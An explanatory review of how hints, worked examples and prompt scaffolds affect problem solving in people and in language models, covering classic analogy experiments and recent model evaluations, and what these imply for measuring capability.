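# Hints and prompt scaffolds in human and language-model problem solving, and what they mean for capability evaluation

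## What are hints and prompt scaffolds, and how is their effect measured?

A hint is information beyond the problem itself that someone gives a solver to help. Psychologists have studied how people use hints since at least the early 1930s. Researchers who test language models, the systems behind chatbots, now vary the help they put in prompts in much the same way. Both groups are most interested in cases where a solver fails, receives one short piece of help and then succeeds.

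In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that anyone can download, for the word that means the belief that countries should run their international relations independently. The model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but the intended word was "unilateralism". When they added one sentence telling the model that the word begins with u, it gave the intended word in all 20 attempts. It never gave that word in 20 new attempts without the letter or in 20 with a wrong letter.

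An examiner who had stopped after the first 21 failures would have concluded that the model did not know the word. That looks wrong, since the model also picked "unilateralism" out of four options every time. But the letter ruled out nearly the whole dictionary, and the model may have searched the remaining words for one that fitted the definition. Xia and colleagues could not separate these two explanations with their controls, and they call this episode unusually clean. Almost every success that follows a hint is open to the same doubt, and how serious it is depends on what kind of help the solver got.

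### Kinds of help

A pointer hint is a statement that something already available is relevant, with no explanation of how. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had students memorise three stories and then attempt a medical puzzle, the radiation problem. Some students also read that "one of the stories you read before will give you a hint". They still had to work out which story, and what to take from it.

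A content hint supplies part of the solution, such as a step, a constraint or a subgoal. The letter u is a content hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), models that had failed a factual question received another, the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. A content hint can also state a fact that the problem leaves unsaid. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote short everyday dilemmas whose answers depend on such a fact, and one version of each dilemma stated it, for instance that a couch is far too heavy to carry.

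A worked example is a similar problem shown with its solution. Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, taught students a method for working out how many plants a couple had bought for their garden, and later gave them a problem about a marching band that can be solved the same way. A worked example contains nothing about the new problem, so it helps only a solver who sees the connection between the two, which a pointer hint can supply.

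A prompt scaffold is a set of instructions that organises how a model works on a problem without adding facts about that problem. The best known is "think step by step". Li and colleagues tried that one and two others, which told the model either to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be met or to break the goal into the steps or resources it needs. A fourth told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was missing. They analysed it separately because it presupposes the contrast they were testing. It adds no facts about the problem, yet it comes close to a content hint, and the boundary is often blurred in this way. Scaffolds can also have very little effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" raised the score of the model GPT-OSS-20B by about one point on two sets of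 factual questions, and the models tested gained nothing from it on a mathematics benchmark.

An agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple harness runs the model's code, returns any error message and lets the model try again. Unlike a prompt scaffold, a harness can add information that was in neither the model nor the question, such as the error message.

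Many AI evaluators call the harness "scaffolding", which causes confusion because the word already had a meaning in education. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, used it for the help an adult gives a child with a task the child cannot yet do alone. The adult does the parts that are too hard and leaves the rest to the child, until the child can do the whole task unaided. This kind of scaffolding is temporary, and its purpose is learning. A harness normally stays in place for as long as the model is in use, and doing the task does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

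### Where in the solving a hint acts

Much of the research on hints concerns analogy, in which a solver uses a solved case (the source) to work on a new problem (the target). *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) gives a business example. A drone maker is considering keeping its drones and charging clients by the flight hour. The first comparison to come to mind is probably the printer sold cheaply to create a market for ink. Bringing a source to mind in this way is called retrieval.

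Mapping means lining up the parts of the source with the parts of the target. The printer comparison fails at this step because printer companies make their margin on ink, whereas spare parts and maintenance would be a cost for the drone maker. Rolls-Royce is a better source because it keeps ownership of its jet engines and charges airlines for the hours they run. Choosing that source over the printer is called matching. Puranam and colleagues point out that laboratory studies usually give people a single source, which removes the need to choose. In their own experiment, they gave people two stories and two target problems and hinted that a useful analogy might exist, but didn't say which story contained it, so a person could remember both stories perfectly and still use the wrong one.

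A pointer hint mainly helps with retrieval. How much people need that help depends partly on how they first encountered the source. Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988), in *Memory access*, found that people were more likely to use earlier clues unprompted if they had first seen them as small problems rather than plain facts. Other hints help with later steps. Novick and Holyoak wrote one hint for retrieval and two for mapping, to find out where people have trouble.

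In the band problem, rows of 12, 8 or 3 always leave one person over, rows of 5 leave nobody over, and the band has between 45 and 200 members. The efficient method is to find the lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3, which is 24, and add one to each of its multiples until the result is divisible by 5 and within the range, which gives 145. The garden problem has the same structure with different numbers. One group of students got no hint. A second group was told that the garden problem was similar and that they should try to use it. A third was also told how the ideas corresponded (band members are like plants, and rows are like kinds of plant), while a fourth was instead told how the numbers corresponded (the 12, 8 and 3 are like the 10, 4 and 5 in the garden problem).

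| Hint | Students who carried the garden method over |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| The garden problem is relevant | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Relevant, plus how the ideas correspond | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Relevant, plus how the numbers correspond | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Explaining how the ideas corresponded added almost nothing to simply telling students to use the source, so they could apparently work out those correspondences themselves. Explaining how the numbers corresponded helped more, but half of the students who had this explanation, the source and the instruction to use it still failed to transfer the method completely. Novick and Holyoak attribute this to a further step, adaptation, in which the solver reworks the old procedure to suit the new problem. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because in a pilot study 9 of 11 students who had never managed to use the method could still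 recall it. The groups are small, and neighbouring rows differ by at most three or four students, but the upward trend across all four rows was statistically reliable on a finer score that gave partial credit.

### Competence and performance

Competence is what a solver knows or can do. Performance is what the solver does on a particular occasion, and it can fall short of competence for many reasons. One reason is task demands, which are difficulties that come from how an ability is tested rather than from the ability itself.

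*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) applies the distinction to models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To test whether it handles English agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Or the researcher can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The question adds a task demand, because the model now has to report on the sentence as well as continue it. Across six models of that period, comparing the probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking the question, or better. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to the question is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammar. They suggest that a model's competence might lie in its probabilities and its performance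 in its answers to prompts. That proposal suits grammar well but is harder to apply to a puzzle of many steps, where no single probability measures the ability to solve it.

Memory researchers make a related distinction between available information, which is stored, and accessible information, which can be produced on demand. Xia and colleagues use these terms in their word experiment, counting a word as available if the model recognises it and produces it when given a small hint about its form.

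Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. Incomplete elicitation leaves an elicitation gap, the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and what the same model achieves with better prompting, tools or training.

### Points, odds and the room left to improve

The hint effect is the solving rate with a hint minus the solving rate without it, in percentage points. A rise from 20% to 50% is a hint effect of 30 points. The measure is easy to understand, but it can mislead when two solvers have different solving rates without the hint.

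The problem is easier to see in terms of odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a solver who succeeds with probability *p*. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. Suppose a hint multiplies every solver's odds by four.

| Rate without the hint | Rate with the hint | Gain in points | Rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 | 3.5 | 4 |
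| 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 1.1 | 4 |

The middle solver gains most in percentage points, the weakest gains most by the ratio of the two rates, and they all gain the same in odds. None of these scales is correct in general. Points measure how many more problems get solved, while odds are closer to a measure of how strong the hint's effect was. But if people start at 50% and a model starts at 5%, a claim that one of them "gains more" may reflect only the choice of scale. Such a claim should hold on more than one scale or come with a reason for preferring the one it uses.

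Real models show the same effect. Li and colleagues studied whether models say to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. Most models get this wrong; the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In seven models, they measured the log odds of "walk" against "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. In each model, the need to bring the car shifted the log odds towards "drive" by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. Six of the seven still favoured walking at 100 metres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had a shift of only 2.5, near the bottom of the range, which multiplies the odds of "drive" by about 12. It got the answer right because its initial preference for walking was weak. The shift here comes from a fact implied by the question rather than from a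 hint, but a hint of constant strength would also change some models' answers and not others'.

When scores are already near the maximum, a hint has little room to raise them. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with models on story analogies, using a prompt that had the models generate their own hints. The larger models scored so close to perfect that the comparison could no longer show whether they found the same items hard as people did. At the floor, where a problem is so hard that nobody solves it with or without the hint, the measured effect is zero even if the hint brought everyone closer to a solution.

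A hint's measured effect also depends on what counts as success. In Novick and Holyoak's experiment, the hints more than doubled the use of the garden method and cut the average working time from 10.8 minutes to 6.7, but the share of students who got the right answer, about 60% overall, did not differ reliably between groups. The students had 15 minutes, long enough to find the answer by slower methods. The hints also told them it was very important to try to use the garden problem, and some may have switched methods to comply. That would be close to a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by the solver's guess about what the experimenter wants.

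### Comparing with and without

In a between-group design, the experimenter gives the hint to some people but not others and compares the groups. Novick and Holyoak used this design, as did Gick and Holyoak in their fourth experiment, where 12 students read the pointer sentence and 15 did not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Gick and Holyoak also checked one likely difference, memory of the key story, and found that the groups recalled about the same amount, roughly 32 and 34 of its 43 component statements. With groups this small, though, a few unusually able students in one group can noticeably shift the result.

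In a within-person design, the same person tries a problem first without the hint and then with it. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but the order can't be reversed because a person can't go back to not knowing the hint. By the second attempt, the person has had more time and has already ruled out some dead ends. Someone who would have found the answer in another ten minutes without the hint is therefore counted as helped by it.

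Gick and Holyoak used this design in their fifth experiment and added a control group of ten, who worked on the problem, took a break to memorise an irrelevant story and then tried again. One solved it before the break, and none of the other nine did afterwards. This is only weak evidence against the break as an explanation, since nine failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the pointer sentence, because no group made a further attempt with the relevant story in mind and no hint.

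This comparison is easy to run with a model, because the experimenter can give the same problem with and without the hint in separate conversations, and nothing carries over between them. But most models answer partly at random, so another try may succeed by luck. Xia and colleagues tested the letter hint only on words that a model had missed 21 times, so the starting rate was zero and any later success would have looked like a gain. They therefore also gave the models 20 more attempts without the letter. In English, these retries alone recovered 11% of the words, compared with 62% with the correct first letter, so the hint effect was about 50 points. A wrong letter lowered the rate to 5%, below the plain retry, so the benefit did not come from adding just any letter.

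Li and colleagues addressed a similar concern by testing an irrelevant clause. One version of a dilemma said that the couch was too heavy to carry, and another said that it had a light gray cover, in a clause of matching length and position. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect. Llama 4 Scout chose correctly about 80% of the time with no added clause, and its share of correct choices was 16 points higher with the relevant clause than with the irrelevant one. Claude Opus 4.6 was already right in almost every sample, so neither clause could have raised its score by much.

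## How much do hints help people?

Much of what psychologists know about pointer hints comes from one puzzle, the radiation problem, which Gick and Holyoak took from a 1945 monograph by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with a malignant stomach tumour. Surgery is impossible, and the patient will die unless the doctor destroys the tumour. A certain kind of ray can destroy it if the rays reach it all at once and at high intensity, but at that intensity they also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays harm neither the healthy tissue nor the tumour. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

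The best-known answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of it unaided, so Gick and Holyoak wrote a story with the same solution. A dictator rules a country from a fortress surrounded by villages, with roads leading out in every direction. A general's army is big enough to capture the fortress if all of it attacks together. But the dictator has mined every road, and although small groups can cross safely, a large force would set off the mines, wreck the road and bring reprisals on the villages. The general therefore splits the army into small groups and sends each along a different road at the same time, so that they reach the fortress together and capture it.

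In the second of their five experiments, some students read this story, some read a less similar one and some read none. Both story groups were told that their story might give them hints, and they could look back at it whenever they liked.

| Story | Students | Solved, fully or partly | Solved fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress | 47 | 76% | 57% |
| Parade | 45 | 49% | 31% |
| None | 50 | 8% | 8% |

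In the parade story, the dictator demands a parade that every part of the country can see and hear at once, and the general again divides the army among the roads. The solution is worded almost identically, but the problem is different because there is no attack and it hardly matters that the soldiers end up in the same place. Even so, the share of people who solved the target problem was about 40 percentage points higher with this partly matching story and a hint than with no story.

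These figures show the combined effect of a story and a hint, since nobody in this experiment had one without the other. They also come from students who had a finished solution in front of them. In the third experiment, 45 students had to solve the general's problem themselves before trying the radiation problem, again with advice to use the first to solve the second. Twenty-two thought of dividing the army, but only nine of those 22 (41%) then divided the rays. Students had proposed about three plans each for the general, so the useful plan was usually one of several, and some students may never have gone back over them all.

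### Remembering a story without seeing that it matters

The fourth experiment isolated the effect of the pointer hint. Students memorised three stories, two of them irrelevant, in what they thought was a memory test. Some also read that one of the stories might help with the problem, and 11 of those 12 solved it (92%), compared with three of the 15 who did not get the hint (20%). Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student in 15 connected the story to the problem without the hint.

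The hint raised the success rate by 72 percentage points and the odds of success 44-fold. The groups were very small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 62% to nearly 100% with the hint and from about 4% to 48% without it. The hint clearly helped, but its true effect could be much smaller.

To solve the problem from the fortress story, a student must remember the story, think of it, match its parts to those of the tumour problem and work out the answer. Gick and Holyoak found that the two groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting does not explain why the students without the hint did worse. The hint did not mention armies or rays or even say which story to use, so it could not have shown anyone how the story matched the problem, yet nearly everyone who read it solved the problem. Because the experimenters assigned the hint at random, the other students could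 presumably have matched the story to the problem and worked out the answer too, but they did not think of the story while they were looking at the problem. On a questionnaire, 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

Two things complicate this result. A student who reads the hint has only three stories to consider and can try each in turn, which would be impractical in ordinary life, where almost anything in memory might be relevant. The hint may also have changed how students thought about the story. Someone preparing for a memory test attends to the wording, and Gick and Holyoak suggest that the hint may have prompted students to extract the more general idea. If so, part of the difficulty was how students had stored the story, even though they had stored all of it.

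The fifth experiment left out the irrelevant stories. Of the 37 students who learned the fortress story, 16 (43%) solved the problem before getting a hint, including two who solved it before they saw the story. Of the 21 who were still stuck, 12 solved it after the hint, bringing the total to 28 (76%), and nine never did. Some students had already worked on the radiation problem for ten minutes before reading the story. They were no more likely to notice the connection than students who read the story first, although one would expect them to be looking for anything useful.

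In typical results for this line of research, about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% solve it with a story, and roughly another 50% solve it once they get a hint (Pedone, 2001). Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later repeated the comparison and again found significantly more analogous solutions with the hint. The 30% may overstate how many people notice the analogy unaided. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, point out that about 10% would have solved the problem anyway, which leaves only 20% or so who may have used the story. Some of those people could have guessed, from being given a story and then a problem, that the experimenter wanted them to connect the two (a demand effect).

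### What makes people notice without a hint

People notice a source more readily when it looks like the problem. Holyoak and Koh wrote a story about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass, so the lab staff aim several weak lasers at it from different sides. The story has the same solution as the radiation problem, and lasers are more like X-rays than soldiers are.

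They then varied the story in two ways. In some versions, ultrasound replaced the lasers, which reduced surface similarity, meaning resemblance in features that don't affect whether the solution works. In some versions, the problem was that no single machine was powerful enough, rather than that the glass was at risk. This reduced structural similarity, meaning resemblance in the features that the solution depends on. Each version went to 15 or 16 students, who did unrelated reasoning problems before seeing the radiation problem.

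| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, glass at risk | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, glass at risk | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, both changes lowered the solution rate by about the same amount. After it, the switch to ultrasound made little difference (68% of students solved the problem with lasers and 64% with ultrasound), but the change in the difficulty still lowered the rate (78% against 54%). This is consistent with surface features mainly helping people to think of a source. A pointer hint directs them to the source, but it doesn't improve how well the source fits the problem.

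People can solve a problem without a hint, even days after learning the source, if the two are similar enough. In another experiment, Holyoak and Koh tested psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, 17 of 21 (81%) solved the lightbulb problem, compared with one of ten students from classes that used other textbooks. Three of the four who failed could not solve the radiation problem either, so they had probably never learned the source. The researchers did not assign students to textbooks at random, but differences between class sections are unlikely to explain a gap of 71 points.

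Most useful analogies are not so obvious. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that a single dissimilar story was no more helpful when people summarised it or were told its underlying principle. They also tried adding a second story, in which a fire chief has a ring of firefighters throw their buckets of water at a blaze all at once. People who read both stories and described how they were alike solved the radiation problem more often, with and without a hint. The better their description captured the shared idea, the more likely they were to succeed. Gick and Holyoak concluded that comparing the stories gives people a schema, a general description of a kind of problem and its solution.

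Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the benefit came from comparing the stories or just from having an extra one, and then whether it lasted. These are six of their conditions, with 15 to 35 students in each.

| What students did | When they got the radiation problem | Solved before the hint | Solved in total | Gain in points |
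|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one relevant story | At once | 25% | 30% | 5 |
| Read two, no comparison | At once | 16% | 74% | 58 |
| Compared two | At once | 47% | 68% | 21 |
| Compared two | After 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% | 60 |
| Compared two | After a week | 7% | 47% | 40 |
| Compared stories under detailed questioning, with a third example | After a week | 74% | 91% | 17 |

Comparing two stories helped people notice that the stories were relevant to the problem. It made them about three times as likely to use the stories unprompted, but hardly changed how many eventually succeeded. The advantage disappeared after half an hour on a different task, when students who had compared the stories did no better than people given no story, about 10% of whom solve the problem. Results were barely worse after a week. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore attribute the loss more to the change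 of setting than to the passage of time, although the two are hard to separate. Time did matter once students had the hint. In that experiment, 65% solved the problem in total after half an hour and 42% after a week.

The last row shows that the difficulty can be overcome. The students answered pointed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods in the stories, and also studied or solved a third example. The experimenters had also reworded the radiation problem to say that the rays must reach the tumour "all at once", where an earlier version mentioned a sustained large dose. A few words in a problem statement can evidently have some of the effect of a hint, even if they don't look like one. In a separate experiment with detailed questioning and a third example, 53% of students solved the problem before the hint with the new wording, compared with 18% with the old.

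Needham and Begg (1991), in *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, object that after an hour of similar cases, students may have expected another. This objection is weaker for the students who came back a week later and spent 15 minutes on a different experiment first. But only 23 students did so, and Catrambone and Holyoak cannot tell whether the questions or the third example made the difference.

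The gains in the table range from 5 to 60 points, even though the puzzle was the same and the hints were nearly the same. Students who had read one relevant story gained almost nothing, probably because they had not processed it deeply enough to use it even when asked to. Students with three examples gained little because most had already solved the puzzle without the hint. A pointer hint helps most when people have learned a source well but don't connect it with the problem, so how much a hint helps depends heavily on what the solver did beforehand. Some of each gain may also come from having a second attempt.

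### Clues that work only when someone announces them

Needham and Begg describe two earlier studies in which people failed to use a more direct clue than the story about a fortress. In one, Weisberg, DiCamillo and Phillips used another of Duncker's puzzles, in which the task is to fix a candle to a wall and the solution is to use a box as a platform. Before attempting it, people memorised pairs of words, including "candle" and "box". This pair raised the solving rate only among people who knew that one of the pairs was relevant.

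In the other study, Perfetto, Bransford and Franks had people judge whether statements were true, then solve trick riddles whose answers the statements almost revealed. In one such riddle, a man married twenty women in his town, all still living, without ever getting divorced or breaking the law. A matching clue is that a minister marries several people each week. People did better than a control group only if the experimenters told them the statements were relevant.

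That result depended on how the experiment was run. Bowden gave people two minutes per riddle instead of 40 seconds, and those who did not know about the clues then did as well as those who did. Ross, Ryan and Tenpenny changed the order of the riddles and again found no benefit without a hint. If Bowden's result is right, a pointer hint works partly by getting people sooner to a clue they would have reached eventually, so the size of the measured hint effect depends on the time limit.

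How people study the clue matters too. Adams and colleagues found that clues worked better as small problems than as plain facts. Needham and Begg kept the wording the same and changed only the task. Sixty students read five stories. Each story had the same solution as a later problem that at most 10% of people solve unaided. Half of the students tried to memorise each story, and half tried to explain why its solution was correct. The experimenter then explained to both groups why it was correct. With no hint that the stories were relevant, the students who had tried to explain solved 90% of the later problems, and those who had memorised solved 69%. The students' own explanations were nearly always wrong, so trying to explain seems to have prepared them to use the right one.

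In a further test, Needham and Begg asked students to recall the stories. The memorisers recalled them better, even though they had been less likely to use them, which strengthens the reading of Gick and Holyoak's result. But even the memorisers' 69% is far above the usual 30% for unprompted use. Five explained stories followed by five matching problems may make the connection easy to guess, so the figures from studies with one story and one problem should not be taken as the normal human rate.

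### Knowing the connection and still failing

People given a pointer hint still have to work out the solution, and some get stuck. In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, students thought aloud, and some of them read a version of the story in which the general sends his whole army down the one road the dictator keeps free of mines. The matching solution is to send the rays down the throat. One student, prompted to use the story, correctly matched the fortress to the tumour and the mined roads to healthy tissue, and concluded that the doctor must find the one safe route. She could not think of one because she assumed some tissue would always be in the way.

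Novick and Holyoak found the same difficulty in arithmetic. Half of the number-hint group carried the garden method over completely, and another 40% did so partly. In a second experiment, 132 students reread the garden problem and its solution for four minutes, then had seven minutes for each of two new problems to solve with the same method. Every student got a hint explaining how either the ideas or the numbers in the garden problem corresponded to those in the new problems.

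Students with the number hint averaged 2.30 on a 0-to-4 scale for use of the method, and those with the idea hint averaged 1.35. Of the students with the number hint, 32% did not manage a complete transfer on either problem. Students with the idea hint could work out 90% of the number correspondences when asked, so the number hint mostly gave people information they could have found themselves. Novick and Holyoak suggest that it helped by showing students which correspondences were important, or by saving them from keeping the numbers in mind.

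A hint about correspondences was not enough because the garden method uses quantities that the band problem never mentions. Solvers have to create these quantities themselves, and the hint does not prevent the mistakes students made in doing so. Some found the lowest common multiple, 24, and stopped. Some doubled it repeatedly, getting 24, 48 and 96, and so skipped numbers they needed to check. Others added the one leftover band member too early and took multiples of 25, or subtracted it.

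Students with higher scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, were more likely to use the method, but scores on a general test of verbal analogies did not predict its use. The tighter time limit was too short for most of the slower methods, so the choice of hint now also affected how many problems students got right. Students given the number hint solved an average of 1.09 of the two problems, compared with 0.76 for those given the idea hint.

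### When a hint changes little, or works unnoticed

In the nine-dot problem, people try to join nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. Almost nobody solves it unaided. In 1981 Weisberg and Alba told people that they had to draw outside the square, and only about a fifth to a quarter then found the answer. People are often said to fail because they wrongly assume the lines must stay inside the square. The hint corrected that assumption, but they still had to find the right four lines among a great many possible ones.

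A similar limit seems to apply to hints for puzzles with many steps. Gick and Holyoak cite work by Reed, Ernst and Banerji on pairs of river-crossing puzzles, in which travellers must cross in a small boat under restrictions. Solving one puzzle helped people with the other only when the experimenters explained how the parts of the two puzzles corresponded.

In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. *The formation and revision of intuitions* (Meyer and Frederick, 2023) reports 59 studies of such intuitions, with more than 72,000 participants, and describes many ways of trying to make people think again. Participants often kept the wrong answer, even when they were looking at simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Unlike people who know they are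 stuck on the radiation problem, someone who is satisfied with 10 cents has little reason to look for help in a hint, and may not use one when it is given.

A hint can also help people without their realizing it. In Maier's two-string problem, published in 1931, people must tie together two strings that hang from the ceiling too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to attach a weight to a string and swing it. Many people found this solution after the experimenter brushed against a string, as if by accident, and set it moving. But as Gick and Holyoak note, they seldom reported having used the cue unless the idea had come to them in stages. The students in Gick and Holyoak's own experiments usually did say that the fortress story had helped. People's own reports are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a hint helped them, and it is much safer to compare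 them with people who never got the hint.

Teachers give help over weeks and want the benefit to last, so research on teaching usually measures what students have learned rather than whether they solved a particular problem with help. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2017) combined 144 experiments on software that supports students while they work on open-ended problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, students with this support scored an average of 0.46 standard deviations higher than students without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with support scored higher than about 68% of those without it. Belland and colleagues found no reliable difference in benefit between software that adjusted its help over time, as a tutor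 would, and software that did not.

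## How much do hints and prompt scaffolds help language models?

Puzzle websites hold many problems with hints already attached, because people who set puzzles often add them. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, where members post riddles, ciphers, logic grids and similar problems. About a fifth of the puzzles come with one or more hints from the person who posted them, who knows the answer. Because the poster writes the hints for that particular puzzle, most are presumably content hints.

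Sharma and colleagues tested nine models on 255 of the text-only puzzles, 40 of which had hints. They then retested the two highest scorers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without the hints.

| Model | Hints on the puzzle | Puzzles | Solved, hints shown | Solved, hints removed | Hint effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | One or more | 38 | 55.3% | 44.7% | 10.5 |
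| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two or more | 17 | 64.7% | 41.2% | 23.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 209 | 78.5% | 79.9% | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One or more | 40 | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Two or more | 19 | 47.4% | 21.1% | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 214 | 69.2% | 68.7% | 0.5 |

Some rows include fewer puzzles than the full set because the comparison excludes puzzles where a run ended in an error. The two runs used identical prompts on puzzles without hints, so those rows show how much scores vary by chance.

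The samples are very small. The 10.5-point drop for GPT-6.1 Sol amounts to four puzzles, and the 15.0-point drop for Opus 5.5 to six. Among the puzzles without hints, between 9 and 13 went from solved to unsolved on the second run, and about as many went the other way. At that rate, roughly two in 40 would change in each direction by chance. A net loss of four puzzles is therefore not far outside what chance could produce, but a net loss of six is harder to attribute to chance, and both models did worse.

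Nearly all the effect came from puzzles with at least two hints. On the 21 puzzles with a single hint, GPT-6.1 Sol solved as many without it as with it, and Opus 5.5 solved one fewer. On puzzles with several hints, the hints multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3.4 for Opus 5.5. Several hints contain more information than one, and the later ones may also give more away, since a setter probably keeps adding hints while nobody finds the answer. The number of hints was not assigned at random, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

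An overall score can hide a hint effect of this size. Of the 247 puzzles GPT-6.1 Sol completed in both runs, it solved 185 in the run with hints and 184 in the run without them. It happened to do slightly better on the unhinted puzzles the second time, which offset the effect of the hints.

### When more help makes things worse

A cleaner way to study the amount of help is to reveal it bit by bit on the same problem. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with two existing versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model: one trained to reason at length before answering, and an "instruct" version trained to answer more briefly. They had the reasoning version work on mathematics problems and cut its written reasoning into episodes at phrases such as "let me verify". They then gave the instruct version each problem with the first episode, then with the first two, and so on, until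 it reached the right answer.

They call the smallest amount that works the minimum effective hint:

*K\** = the smallest *k* for which the model answers correctly, given the problem and episodes 1 to *k*

*K\** is zero if the model needs no help. On a set of 1,000 hard problems, the instruct version solved about 36% with no hint and another 26% when given part of the reasoning, which was around two in five of the problems it had failed unaided. It failed the remaining 38% even with partial hints. On three sets of competition problems, the successes needed on average only 27.5% of the episodes, and most of the useful episodes came early.

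Adding more of the reasoning often undid the gain. The instruct version kept succeeding with every longer hint after its first success on only 25–32% of the competition problems, and on the rest it failed again at some point. Fan and colleagues suggest that later episodes can distract the model, and that a few pivotal steps matter more than the amount of text. This is plausible, because a reasoning model's written work contains doubts and abandoned attempts as well as progress. Some of the changes between success and failure may be luck, though, since a model that solves a problem half the time will sometimes succeed with one hint and fail with the next whatever they contain.

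Two features of the method probably make the hints look more effective than they are. The search gives the model a new attempt at every hint length, so plain retries might also have produced some of the successes. The episodes also end where the reasoning version starts to check its work, so a single episode can contain a complete attempt, including an answer that the instruct version may only need to copy.

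A planned series of hints seems less likely to mislead the model. In *HintMR* (2026), small models solved mathematics problems more reliably with an ordered sequence of hints than with the problem alone. In one example, the first hint was poor, but later hints led the model back to a workable approach, and it reached the right answer after seven hints. This fits the puzzle results, where several hints helped but single hints did very little.

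### Brainteasers

A larger set of puzzles gives a better idea of how much a single hint helps. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used the hardest brainteasers from another puzzle website, Braingle. Removing unclear ones left 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles, each with a hint from either the site or students in a university mathematics club. Seven models attempted the puzzles with and without the hints, and every prompt asked for a step-by-step solution.

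With a hint, five of the seven models did better on the mathematics puzzles and all seven did better on the logic puzzles. The average gains were small, at 2.0 points on mathematics and 3.5 on logic. The largest gain for a single model was 5.6 points, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics (66.8% to 72.4%). OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, went from 79.6% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 68.4% to 70.0% on logic. With about 240 puzzles in each set, a three-point gain for one model could easily be chance, but 12 gains out of 14 suggest that hints do help a little. They did not help reliably on the 50 hardest mathematics puzzles, where o3 scored 66% with or without the hint and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 46% to 36%.

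The hints also made the models rely less on brute force, or trying possibilities one after another until something fit. Such a change can matter even when the score hardly changes. Similarly, Novick and Holyoak's students worked faster with a hint but did not get reliably more right answers.

Han and colleagues describe a case in which o3 used several clues in an inefficient order. The puzzle asks for a six-digit number. In one long clue, the solver adds the number to five rearrangements of itself, and the first and last digits of the total match the number's last two digits in some order. The rearrangements are all rotations of the number, so every digit appears once in each column and the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. In a second clue, the sum of the digits equals the number formed by the last two. Given the second clue, the long clue means only that the last two digits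 add up to less than 10.

The human solution on the website starts from this clue and quickly narrows the possibilities. o3 left the clue until the end, so it had many more candidates to check, and it checked them by writing out all six numbers and adding them, without ever finding the shortcut. Han and colleagues think that o3 tends to leave the longest and most complicated-looking clues until last. That is a guess from a single puzzle, and the clues were part of the puzzle rather than extra help. But the example does show how a model can have all the information it needs and get little out of the most useful part.

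### Hints in earlier models

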